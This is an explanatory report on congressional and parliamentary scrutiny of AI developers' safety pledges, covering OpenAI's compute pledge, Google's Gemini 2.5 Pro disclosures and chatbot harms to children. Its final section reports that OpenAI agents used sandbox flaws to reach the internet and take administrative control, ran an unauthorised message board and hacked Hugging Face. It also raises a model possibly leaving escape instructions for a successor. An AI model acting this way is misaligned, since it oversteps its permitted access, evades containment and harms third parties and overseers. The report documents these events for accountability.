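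But Kwon was wrong, or at least very imprecise, to say that the pledge had always covered safety in general. OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. If those efforts count towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it would have to do anyway to sell its products. Mowshowitz calls Kwon's version a lie. There is no direct evidence of what Kwon believed, but "always" is very hard to reconcile with what OpenAI published.

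The size of a 20% computing pledge depends on whether the percentage applies to the firm's capacity when it made the pledge or to its capacity later. Suppose a firm can do 100 units of computing a year when it makes its pledge, and its capacity later grows to 400. A fifth of the original capacity is 20 units, or 5% of the new total, while a fifth of the new total is 80 units. A member of the public who hears "20% of our computing power" will probably expect 80 units.

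The firm can reduce the figure further through its choice of schedule. If it promised safety research 20 units in each of four years, it must provide 80 units altogether. If it promised 20 units in total over the four years, it could provide 5 units a year, which is 1.25% of the larger capacity, or 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. One of Kahn's sources described nearly the same range of possibilities at OpenAI. As the firm grows, a promise fixed to its old capacity takes up a smaller share of its current capacity, so it has a reason to wait.

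### Whether OpenAI kept the compute pledge

The Superalignment team did not get the support that the announcement led people to expect. According to Kahn's sources, the requests that executives turned down were for "flex" compute, spare capacity for projects that came up between quarterly budget meetings. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn's questions.

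The team still produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and the rest of the board tried to remove Altman and failed. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the failed attempt to remove Altman cannot fully explain why OpenAI gave the team so little.

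The New Yorker's 2026 figure of 1% to 2% fits this account, and Tech Brew adds that the team's share was on the oldest hardware. Old chips do less work than new ones, so a share counted in chips would overstate what the team could do with them. But the figure alone does not prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. On the even schedule in the example, the firm owes 5% of its original capacity each year. If its capacity has since doubled, 2% of the new total is 4% of the original, which is close to the 5% owed. On the schedule that leaves most of the work to the last year, 1% or 2% is enough for now.

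OpenAI could even defend a late schedule on scientific grounds. Its 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as a human at alignment research, and only then to "use vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. A team following that plan would need most of its computing power near the end. But Kwon did not make this argument, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team weakens it.

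Some testimony supports OpenAI. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over much of the alignment work after Sutskever and Leike left, resigned within a week of Kwon's letter to join Anthropic. He told colleagues that he was not leaving for lack of support and that the company's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", though he gave no figures. He was well placed to know, and since he was joining a competitor, he had no obvious need to flatter OpenAI. But people tend to be polite in farewell notes, and Mowshowitz found his stated reason for leaving, a wish to return to hands-on technical work, implausible.

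The loss of staff makes it less likely that other teams were using the missing share of computing power. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the employees who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. This is one critic's estimate, and a small group can use a great deal of computing power, but OpenAI would still need people to do the research that the pledge was meant to support.

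By 2026 it was doubtful whether OpenAI still regarded that research as a distinct field. When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similar disaster, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A company devoting a large reserve of computing power to this problem could presumably have named someone who worked on it, though an offhand remark is poor evidence about a budget.

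OpenAI therefore seems to have broken the pledge as most people understood it in 2023. There is no proof that it has broken the literal promise, partly because the four years do not end until July 2027. To settle that question, OpenAI would have to disclose how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since spent on aligning superintelligence. Kwon gave neither figure when he wrote that the company was still upholding the commitment.

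### The employee agreements

OpenAI's record on the exit agreements is better. Kwon confirmed that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements or cancel vested equity, whatever a former employee had signed. Outsiders can check this promise fairly well, because the people it protects have it in writing and would have good reason to publicise a breach.

One of two gaps was the exception, unchanged since May, for mutual agreements, which bind the company too. Mowshowitz points out that Kwon's wording would let OpenAI insist on mutual agreements in future. An employee who signed one would gain something in return, but the public would still not hear what that person knew. The exception would be easier to judge if Kwon had told the senators how many people it covered.

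The other gap concerned the sale of shares. Because OpenAI was a private company, its employees could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. They depended largely on tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from staff. If OpenAI excluded former employees from these sales, they would keep all their vested equity but might be unable to sell any of it. On this point, Kwon said only that OpenAI did not cancel equity.

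He may not have meant anything sinister by it. After the scandal in May, excluding a critic from a sale would have brought OpenAI a lot of bad publicity, so it would have given up little by clearly promising not to do so. Without that promise, a former employee with most of their wealth in OpenAI shares still had a reason to keep quiet, even if the company never intended to exclude anyone.

It is harder to tell whether employees were free to speak to the government. Kwon relied on the handbook and the hotline, but neither can replace a contract that plainly permits reports to a regulator. The revised agreements that Grassley requested would have shown whether OpenAI's contracts did so. Mowshowitz also criticises Kwon for not admitting that the earlier contracts were clearly illegal. That is asking too much, since the SEC had not found this and few companies would confess voluntarily while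 a complaint was pending.

### The GPT-4o tests

Kwon's reply about GPT-4o relied on a procedure that OpenAI had promised to follow. Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's preparedness team, had described the framework to senators in an earlier statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office. OpenAI would set thresholds that triggered changes in how it secured, developed and released its models. The team would summarise its evidence in regular reports and recommend changes, and an advisory body would bring in experts from across the company. Madry did not promise any particular length of testing, so a one-week schedule did not in itself break his pledges.

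The more serious charge is that OpenAI did not follow its own framework. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who tracks AI companies' safety promises, compared OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o with the published text. Mowshowitz, drawing on this work, concludes that OpenAI did not comply and did not admit it. He also thinks its choices were reasonable in practice, because GPT-4o was not a big advance on GPT-4 and was unlikely to be much more dangerous. He objects to the secrecy. Outsiders cannot tell a sensible exception to safety rules from a careless one unless the company discloses the exception and explains it.

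That objection applies to Kwon's letter too. He cited the framework to the senators as evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously, but its only significant test had been GPT-4o, and there was already a public dispute about the result. The senators' questions did not require him to mention the dispute, but it was the most relevant fact about the framework, and leaving it out gave them too favourable a picture.

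Kwon's claim that independent experts test OpenAI's systems before release raises a similar difficulty, because it can be true whether the experts have two months or two days, and whether they examine the final model or an early version. The decisions to hold back Sora and the voice generator are easier to confirm, since anyone could see that OpenAI had not released them to the public. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for waiting, but notes that it also had practical reasons to do so and that the dangers were fairly ordinary.

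In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence by itself (Saunders, 2024). He wanted companies to share the results of their safety tests and Congress to create an independent body to oversee them. His loss of faith is one man's judgement, but his remedy addresses the weakness in Kwon's letter. The senators could check what Kwon wrote about the exit agreements against documents held by former staff, but OpenAI held nearly all the evidence about the computing power and the tests.

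## The 2025 UK letter to Google DeepMind and the dispute over the Seoul commitments

On 29 August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a safety report. Outsiders can judge this accusation more easily than most of those against OpenAI, because Google's release dates, its safety documents and the wording of its promise are public. The dispute is mostly about what the promise meant. The main missing facts concern the outside testers, especially when they received the model.

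### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Most of the dates below come from its background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and the rest from press reports and Google's posts.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, with no safety results |
| Late March | Google opens the model to all users of its Gemini app |
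| After 25 March, exact date unknown | The UK AI Security Institute receives the model |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini tells TechCrunch that the model has no card because it is experimental |
| 16 April | Google releases a "preview" version and the first model card, which does not mention outside testing |
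| 28 April | Google expands the card and mentions unnamed outside testers |
| June | Google publishes a full technical report |
| 29 August | PauseAI publishes the open letter; Google responds in the press |

*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), the release announcement by Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, calls the model Google's most intelligent and reports its scores in mathematics, science and coding, but gives no results from safety tests. The model was first available in Google AI Studio, a website for developers, and to paying subscribers in the Gemini app. Within days anyone with the app could use it, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March*.

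Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages in the first model card, though TIME later counted eight. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and complained that it lacked important results, such as those from red-teaming. He suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate" and said the company would publish one fuller report for each family of models.

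That report, also titled *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and written by Google's Gemini Team, contains the safety findings the public had been waiting for. Google's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of these levels, but it crossed an alert threshold, set well below the critical level, for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. In one set of hacking challenges, it solved 6 of the 12 hardest, which were set at the level of an experienced professional. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. The findings were reassuring overall, but the public had good reason to want the warning about cyberattacks early.

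### The letter and its signatories

PauseAI wants a moratorium on the most advanced AI development until developers can ensure that their systems will be safe. It protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June, and PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) lists the same three demands that later appeared in the letter. Its volunteers then emailed their MPs asking them to sign it. Joseph Miller, the group's British director, told TIME that PauseAI was worried about other companies too and had picked Google because it was close by.

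PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories, though press reports gave the number as 60. At Westminster, 14 MPs and 22 members of the House of Lords signed, including the bishops of Oxford and Leeds. The other 27 signatories belong to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The best-known signatories include Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

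PauseAI counts signatories from more than ten political parties. The 14 MPs are all four Greens, all four members of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, three Labour members, two Conservatives and an independent. The letter had broad support across parties but very little from Labour, which was in government with around 400 MPs and was the only party that could have changed the law.

The letter is addressed to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and comes from PauseAI's address in London. It sets no deadline for a reply. The signatories alleged a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They made four specific complaints:

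- Google published no safety evaluation report when it released the model on 25 March.
- The model card that followed was minimal and had no substantive detail about outside evaluations.
- Google refused to tell journalists whether government bodies such as the AI Security Institute had taken part in testing.
- Google treated the "experimental" label as an excuse, although anyone on the internet could use the model.

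The legislators asked Google to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model, publish a timetable for its future safety reports, and state for every release which government agencies and independent groups were testing the model and exactly when.

In July, a minister had already answered a written question about Gemini 2.5 Pro without saying whether Google had complied with its commitments. She said that the government expected companies "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She added that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with the major developers, including Google DeepMind, and she welcomed a framework that Google had recently published.

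### Google's answer

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul ones, and that its models undergo rigorous checks "by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported the same statement. Google appears never to have replied publicly to the signatories, though it may have written to them privately.

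Google disclosed to TIME that it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute, something it had declined to confirm in April, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that the institute had received the model only after the 25 March release. This admission helps the signatories' case more than anything they knew when they wrote the letter.

The rest of Google's defence comes from its statements in April. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before the production launch, when it would publish the model card. She said Google had already run its safety tests. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the tests included evaluations by the development team and separate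 "assurance evaluations".

Google could make a respectable case that it kept the Seoul commitments. It assessed the model before releasing it and published more as the model matured: a short model card at the preview stage, a longer one twelve days later and a full report in June. The commitments include no deadline for these documents. Google also used outside testers and eventually described their work.

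Google had already used the experimental category for an earlier model, so it did not invent the category to excuse a late document. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, noted that Google publishes technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of its model cards, has no card for the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro and includes a footnote explaining that Google released that model "as an experimental model only". This supports Google's claim that its practice is consistent. It also shows why critics disliked the practice, since a company could avoid publishing a card for a model by never declaring it finished.

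### The clauses in dispute

AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments contains four passages relevant to the letter. The last two columns matter most because the qualifications differ between passages.

| Passage | What companies promised | Exceptions and qualifications | Date or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of best practices | To "publicly report" a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses | None | None |
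| Paragraph I | To assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deploying it, and to consider outside evaluations | Outside evaluations only "as appropriate" | Before deployment, for the assessment |
| Paragraph VII | To be publicly transparent about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI | Companies may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information, if the harm is disproportionate to the benefit to society | None |
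| Paragraph VIII | To explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, civil society and academics help to assess risks | None for secrecy, but "if at all" allows for no outside involvement | None |

The signatories based their case mainly on the wrong paragraph of the Seoul commitments. They wrote that Google had released the model without the transparency that paragraph VIII required, and gave the missing safety report as the first example. But paragraph VIII covers only the role of outsiders. The promise to be open about a company's own tests is in paragraph VII, which has the widest exception. The signatories quoted the words "public transparency" from paragraph VII without citing its number or mentioning the exception. PauseAI's background paper does not mention paragraph VII. It accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I and of "explicitly" violating paragraph VIII.

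The commitments apply only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Google could not easily argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell outside this definition, because it had said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". OpenAI made that argument about GPT-4.1 in April 2025, when it declined to publish a safety report, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

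### Whether an experimental release is deployment

The Seoul text does not define "deploy", so Google could reasonably say that some trials do not count as deployment. A developer that lets a few hundred invited users try an unfinished model is still developing it, and may find faults its own staff would miss. If every such trial counted as deployment, companies might run fewer of them.

Anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio from the first day, and within days Google had extended it to what TIME describes as hundreds of millions of free users. The company wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Doshi gave her account of limited experimental releases on 3 April, after this expansion, when it no longer described the model accurately.

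Steven Croft, the bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that sells a vehicle and asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. The comparison exaggerates the danger of a model that stayed below Google's thresholds for severe harm, but he was right that the "experimental" label makes no difference. The Seoul commitments aim to prevent severe harm, and a person can misuse a model equally well whether its maker calls it experimental or finished. On any ordinary reading, Google had deployed the model by the end of March at the latest, and probably on 25 March.

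Paragraph I requires a company to assess a model before deploying it, but not to publish the assessment by then. If Google finished its tests before 25 March, as it says, it kept this part of the promise even if the experimental release was a deployment. Showing that the release was a deployment would not by itself prove a breach, so the signatories' argument establishes less than they supposed. The date of deployment does determine which tests were early enough to count, and the AI Security Institute's tests were too late.

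### Whether Google tested the model in time

Some evidence supports Google's account of its internal tests. The Gemini Team say that people outside the development team run the assurance evaluations and report to a council that reviews each release, which would make little sense after the release. The team also tested a version labelled 03-25 for deceptive behaviour, and that label matches the date of the first release. This shows that Google tested the right version, but not that it did so before releasing it. Bankston's suspicion that the tests were unfinished could therefore still be right, and only Google's internal records could settle the question.

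The outside tests appear to have come after the model's first release. According to the technical report, outside groups had several weeks with a version labelled 05-06, which, if the label is a date, came six weeks after that release. The groups could question the model and turn down its safety filters, but had no access to its inner workings. They designed their own tests, and Google paid them for their time. They did not test the final version.

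Google had already mentioned outside testers in its model card of 28 April, so these cannot have been the only arrangements unless some groups received the 05-06 version early. Google gave TIME no dates for Apollo Research, Dreadnode or Vaultis. One of them may therefore have tested the model before 25 March, but it is equally possible that no outsider did.

Even if no outsider tested the model before release, Google would not clearly have broken paragraph I, because a company need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI seems to accept this when it speaks of the spirit of the paragraph. But its argument from the paragraph's purpose is good. The main reason to have an institute test models is so that it can warn people before release, and it cannot do that if it receives a model after the public does. Google had also given the institute earlier Gemini models. Google has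 not explained why an outside test before release would have been inappropriate for the most capable model it had built.

The text supports a role for the British institute less clearly than the letter's signatories assumed. Paragraph I's examples of outside evaluators are independent third parties, a company's "home governments" and other bodies those governments consider appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which Nolan and Kahn took to be the United States for Google. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind". Britain can fairly claim to be a home government on that wording, but Google can fairly reply that the parent company made the promise, and the text doesn't settle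 the question.

### Whether the safety report was late

Some of Google's critics described a stricter promise than the one it had made. Viscount Colville, who later signed the letter, told the House of Lords in July that companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit not to release frontier models without a safety card explaining who had tested them and how (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Seoul commitments contain no such rule. If they had, Google would clearly have broken it on 25 March.

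The letter's signatories have to argue that a promise to be transparent includes publishing information in time for it to be useful. This is how people normally understand such promises. A safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model or object to its release, and it loses much of its value once a newer version has replaced the model. A company that wanted a month or two to write its report could have said so when it signed the Seoul commitments.

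A strict same-day rule would have drawbacks, since a company with a fixed launch date might shorten its tests to finish the paperwork, or move safety staff from testing to writing it. A short, predictable delay might well be better for safety, and 22 days for a first card does not look outrageous by that standard. But Google had not announced a delay in advance, and critics learned of its practice only after they noticed that the card was missing.

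Google said it had finished testing before the release, which makes the delay harder to justify. If so, it had results on 25 March and could have published a summary with the launch post, which included a large table of benchmark scores. If it had not finished, its assurances in April were misleading. The remaining explanation is that Google needed weeks to write up the results and review them internally, which is believable for a long technical report but much less so for a few pages.

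The exception in paragraph VII does little to justify Google's delay. A developer has good reason to withhold details that might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. But the expanded card, which TIME put at 17 pages, gave details of specific evaluations 34 days after the release. It is hard to see why Google had to withhold all of this information in March if it could safely publish it in April.

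Google could perhaps present its separate treatment of experimental models as a change of approach, which the Seoul commitments allow if the company explains it publicly. The nearest thing to an explanation was Doshi's interview with TechCrunch nine days after the release.

The late report therefore fits badly with the purpose of the Seoul commitments but did not break any deadline in them. The letter's signatories might have had a stronger case under the White House commitments of 2023, which Google had also signed. Those require a report for significant new public releases, so the signatories would not have had to argue about the meaning of deployment. The White House commitments also specify what the report should cover, and Nolan and Kahn thought they almost certainly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They do not set a date either, but a promise to report on each release more naturally means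 reporting at about the time of the release. PauseAI presumably preferred the Seoul text because the British government had helped to write it.

The letter's signatories also wrote that Google would be "among the first" to abandon the standards. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. By the end of August, xAI, another Seoul signatory, had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. These cases don't excuse Google, but if a 22-day delay counts as a breach, then OpenAI also committed one, and xAI's was worse.

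### Whether Google had to name its testers

The signatories' strongest argument rests on Paragraph VIII, although they asked for more than it requires. Under it, a company must explain how outsiders "are involved in the process" of assessing risk. The examples are broad groups, such as governments and academics, so a company could comply without naming any organisation. Baroness Kidron argued that the public needs to know who the testers are. This is a good argument, because nobody can judge the skill or independence of an anonymous tester, particularly one the developer has paid. However, it supports a stronger commitment than the one Google made.

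The words "if at all" allow a company to use no outside testers, but it must still say whether it used any. The exception for sensitive information does not apply here, because paragraph VII limits it to paragraphs I to VI. Google therefore had to disclose something about outside involvement, including, on a natural reading, whether governments took part.

Google was slow to disclose details of its outside testing. The first model card did not mention outside testers. In the 28 April version, Google referred to "third-party external testers" without saying what kind. In the June report, it explained how the tests worked and said that the groups "included civil society and commercial organizations". Google did not mention governments until August, five months after the release, and then only in statements to journalists.

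Google's best defence is that paragraph VIII concerns a company's general process, not each model. The paragraph refers to "models and systems" in the plural, and Google had described its programme of outside testing in an earlier report on Gemini 1.5. On this view, a company that has explained its normal procedure does not have to explain it again at every launch. The signatories' third request, for details about "each model release", suggests that paragraph VIII did not clearly require them.

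This defence is stronger for the commercial testers than for the AI Security Institute. A general description is adequate as long as the company follows it, but readers who knew that Google had given earlier Gemini models to the institute would have wrongly assumed that it had done the same before this release. Google did not correct that assumption when Nolan and Kahn asked. Declining to answer was not in itself a breach, since Google had not promised to answer every question. Still, their yes-or-no question was almost word for word the one that companies commit to address in paragraph VIII.

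The omission is more serious if the institute had tested the model by June, because Google's report that month described its outside testers but left out a government body. If the institute began later, the June report was accurate and Google was only slow to mention the tests. Google has said only that it shared the model after 25 March.

The signatories' three requests would have filled gaps in the Seoul text, which has no definition of deployment, no timetable for reports and no rule about naming testers. The requests were sensible, and a company that agreed to them would have left much less to argue about at its next release. But they are hard to square with the signatories' insistence that the dispute was "not a matter of semantics or technicalities". Google's defence about when the safety report was due depended on such points.

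## Congressional probes of AI developers in 2025 and 2026

The disputes over OpenAI's computing power and Google's missing model card were largely about what the companies had promised. From 2025, members of Congress wrote mostly about harm, first to children who used chatbots and later to a company that OpenAI's models had hacked. A legislator who alleges harm must show that the company's product caused it, but need not show that the company broke a promise.

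### Companion chatbots

On 2 April 2025 two Democratic senators, Alex Padilla of California and Peter Welch of Vermont, wrote to Character.AI, Chai and Luka, which makes Replika. All three companies make companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend, a celebrity or a fictional character. Welch had also signed the first of the 2024 letters to OpenAI. The senators acted after reports linked such apps to self-harm, according to *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (Office of Senator Welch, 2025). In one case, a 14-year-old boy in Florida had killed himself after long exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot.

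In their letter to Chai (Office of Senator Padilla, 2025), the senators asked four questions. They wanted to know what safety measures the company had introduced, when, and how well they worked, and they asked about its training data, its safety staff, and its care for workers who have to look at disturbing material. Character.AI and Chai had both recently added safety features, and a timeline would have shown whether they had done much before the lawsuits and complaints began.

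Padilla and Welch wrote that at least two people had died by suicide since 2023 after extensive conversations with chatbots, and that the harms were therefore "not speculative". The order of events does not prove that the chatbots caused the deaths, because someone who is lonely or ill may talk to a chatbot more and also be at greater risk of suicide. The companies' own tests of their safety measures would be better evidence, and the senators were right to ask for them.

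The senators did not write for a committee and set no deadline. Futurism reported that Character.AI told CNN it took the senators' concerns "very seriously" and was in contact with both offices, while Luka and Chai did not respond to CNN. Those two companies may have answered the senators privately. Schiff and Padilla (2025), California's two senators, later wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to ask for a briefing by 31 October on how its review of chatbots would deal with the risks to children.

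### Meta's rules on chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic" and "sensual" conversations with children. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation on 15 August as chair of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. In his letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) wrote that the rules reportedly let a chatbot tell an eight-year-old that the child's body was "a work of art". He said Meta had confirmed the reports and withdrawn the passages only after the press found them. He wanted to know whether Meta's products enabled crimes against children, and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards.

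In 2024 legislators had mostly asked OpenAI for statements, but Hawley asked Meta for documents. He requested every draft and version of the rules, which Meta called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", and records of who had changed them and why. He also wanted safety reviews, incident logs, and drafts of what Meta had told users, Congress and the FTC about protecting minors. His staff could compare those statements with the rules in force at the time to find out whether Meta had misled anyone. The deadline was 19 September.

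ARY News' *Meta probed over AI chatbot talk with children* reports that, in a brief public response, a Meta spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the company had "clear policies" prohibiting content that sexualises children. Meta had by then withdrawn the disputed passages, so this statement about its current policies did not explain who had approved the earlier ones or how long they had applied.

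Hawley also joined a bipartisan group of senators who wrote to Zuckerberg about the same reports. They pressed Meta to stop targeting advertisements at minors, refer users to mental health services, and spend more on research into how chatbots affect children's development, according to *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots* from the Office of Senator Schatz. Meta could do all of this without admitting anything about its old rules, which would be harder when answering Hawley's document requests.

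The subcommittee held a hearing on 16 September. Zuckerberg declined an invitation to testify, and Hawley then renewed it. To subpoena him, Hawley would have needed the consent of the subcommittee's senior Democrat or a committee vote. He might well have got either, since Democrats were also angry with Meta.

Three parents testified at the hearing about what chatbots had done to their children, so it did not depend on Meta's cooperation. The Office of Senator Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025) quotes one mother, identified as Jane Doe, who said that Apple's app store had listed Character.AI as "fun and safe", with an age rating of 12 and over. Within months of downloading it, her son had panic attacks every day, lost 20 pounds and cut his arm with a knife in front of her. Part of her complaint is that the app was not as safe as advertised. Parents may rely on such claims when deciding whether to allow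 an app, so the FTC could probably treat a false one as deceptive.

### The wider chatbot inquiry

Two days after the hearing, Hawley sent document requests to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap as well as Meta, with a deadline of 17 October. His office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) accuses AI companies, including OpenAI, of misleading Congress and parents about their chatbot policies.

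Hawley (2025) attached 14 requests of very uneven quality to the version for Meta. Some were precise, such as how many users were under 18 and how many hours they spent with the chatbots, with separate figures for the daytime and for 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. A company could probably find this out easily, and heavy use by children at night would be worrying whatever the chatbot was telling them. Other requests were nearly impossible to meet. No company can list "all instances" in which its chatbot failed to block harmful content, because it does not know about the ones it missed. Meta could also object that the last request, for all documents related to any of the other questions, was unreasonably broad. Another request was about users "in the State", an odd phrase in a federal inquiry, so somebody may have copied it from a state investigation.

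Just before the hearing, the FTC began its own inquiry into seven chatbot providers, asking how they build, test and make money from their systems. Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) names six of the seven, including all five companies that received Hawley's requests. Around the start of October, two senior Republican senators wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Character.AI about age checks, content restrictions, human auditing and the reporting of safety incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Escalates Probe Into AI Companies Over Youth Safety* (2025). OpenAI, Google and Character.AI were therefore dealing with three inquiries at once, so outsiders could not easily tell which inquiry was responsible for any change these companies made to their chatbots that autumn.

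The material the five companies gave Hawley does not appear to be public. The clearest follow-up was the GUARD Act, which Hawley sponsored and which would bar companies from providing companion chatbots to anyone under 18. Senators introduced it in October 2025, the month after the hearing, and the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senators Push Crackdown On AI Chatbots*.

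In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four more proposals on children's safety online, some of them about chatbots. The House had already passed a rival package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers still had to agree on a text.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. OpenAI published an account of the incident on 26 August. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares that account with the charges that followed.

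The models were agents that could carry out long tasks by themselves. On 12 May one posted the first entry on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. On 26 May the agents exploited a flaw that gave them access to the internet, and a month later another flaw gave them administrative control. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the internet access in late May but, according to the company, did not understand what they implied. In July OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests, and the agents soon set up the message board again. Between 10 and 12 July they found and used credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI's security staff spotted unusual activity on 19 July and connected it with the breach the next day.

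METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, also investigated and counted about 1,200 agents that had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board. It found that about 700 of these agents had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI had already admitted the central facts of the breach, so legislators who wrote to the company had a big advantage over the senators of 2024. They could focus on why the breach had happened, who had known about the danger, and what OpenAI had left out.

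### The House Democrats' letters to OpenAI and Anthropic

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and dozens of other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI on 10 August. They wrote to Anthropic the same day about a security lapse of its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, singles out a question in the OpenAI letter about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

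House Democrats also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but as the minority they could not compel it. Most House committee chairs, all of them Republicans, could issue a subpoena without the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, so Stanciuc's headline that only he could make it happen is a little too strong.

Both companies replied in writing. OpenAI's reply was dated 31 August, a week after the deadline and five days after it had published its account of the breach. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Representative Casar, 2026) links to both replies and explains that Casar thought them "insufficient" because neither company had released the logs he had asked for, which are detailed records of what the models did.

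Casar conceded that OpenAI's reply revealed "significant security errors" by OpenAI and by the maker of some software it relied on, including poor sandboxing. Sandboxing seals off a program so that it cannot reach other systems. The legislators had no power to compel an answer, but the one they got embarrassed the company. It is less clear how much of the information was new, because OpenAI had already published a long report.

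The companies had a fair reason not to publish the logs, which might have shown other people how to repeat the attack. They could still have let congressional staff read the logs in private. Hawley had offered the chatbot companies a confidentiality agreement for this sort of material.

Casar criticised Anthropic more harshly, writing that it had failed to fully answer most of the questions, including how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. He had also asked whether Anthropic had told anyone about these events and which of its systems a compromised model could reach. A company might reasonably withhold the last answer to avoid helping attackers. A count of incidents seems less likely to help them, although Anthropic may not have kept one. Casar is a critic of both companies and was judging answers to his own questions, but he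 published the replies, so readers can check his assessment.

He gave both companies until 15 September to do better. Meanwhile, he agreed to sponsor the House version of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator sets safety rules. The bill has not become law.

### The Senate investigation of OpenAI

Hawley opened his own investigation with a letter to Altman, which Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) dates to 9 September. This time he wrote as chair of a disaster management subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). He asked 16 questions and requested answers by 1 October, along with internal communications and records of how OpenAI's leaders had made their decisions.

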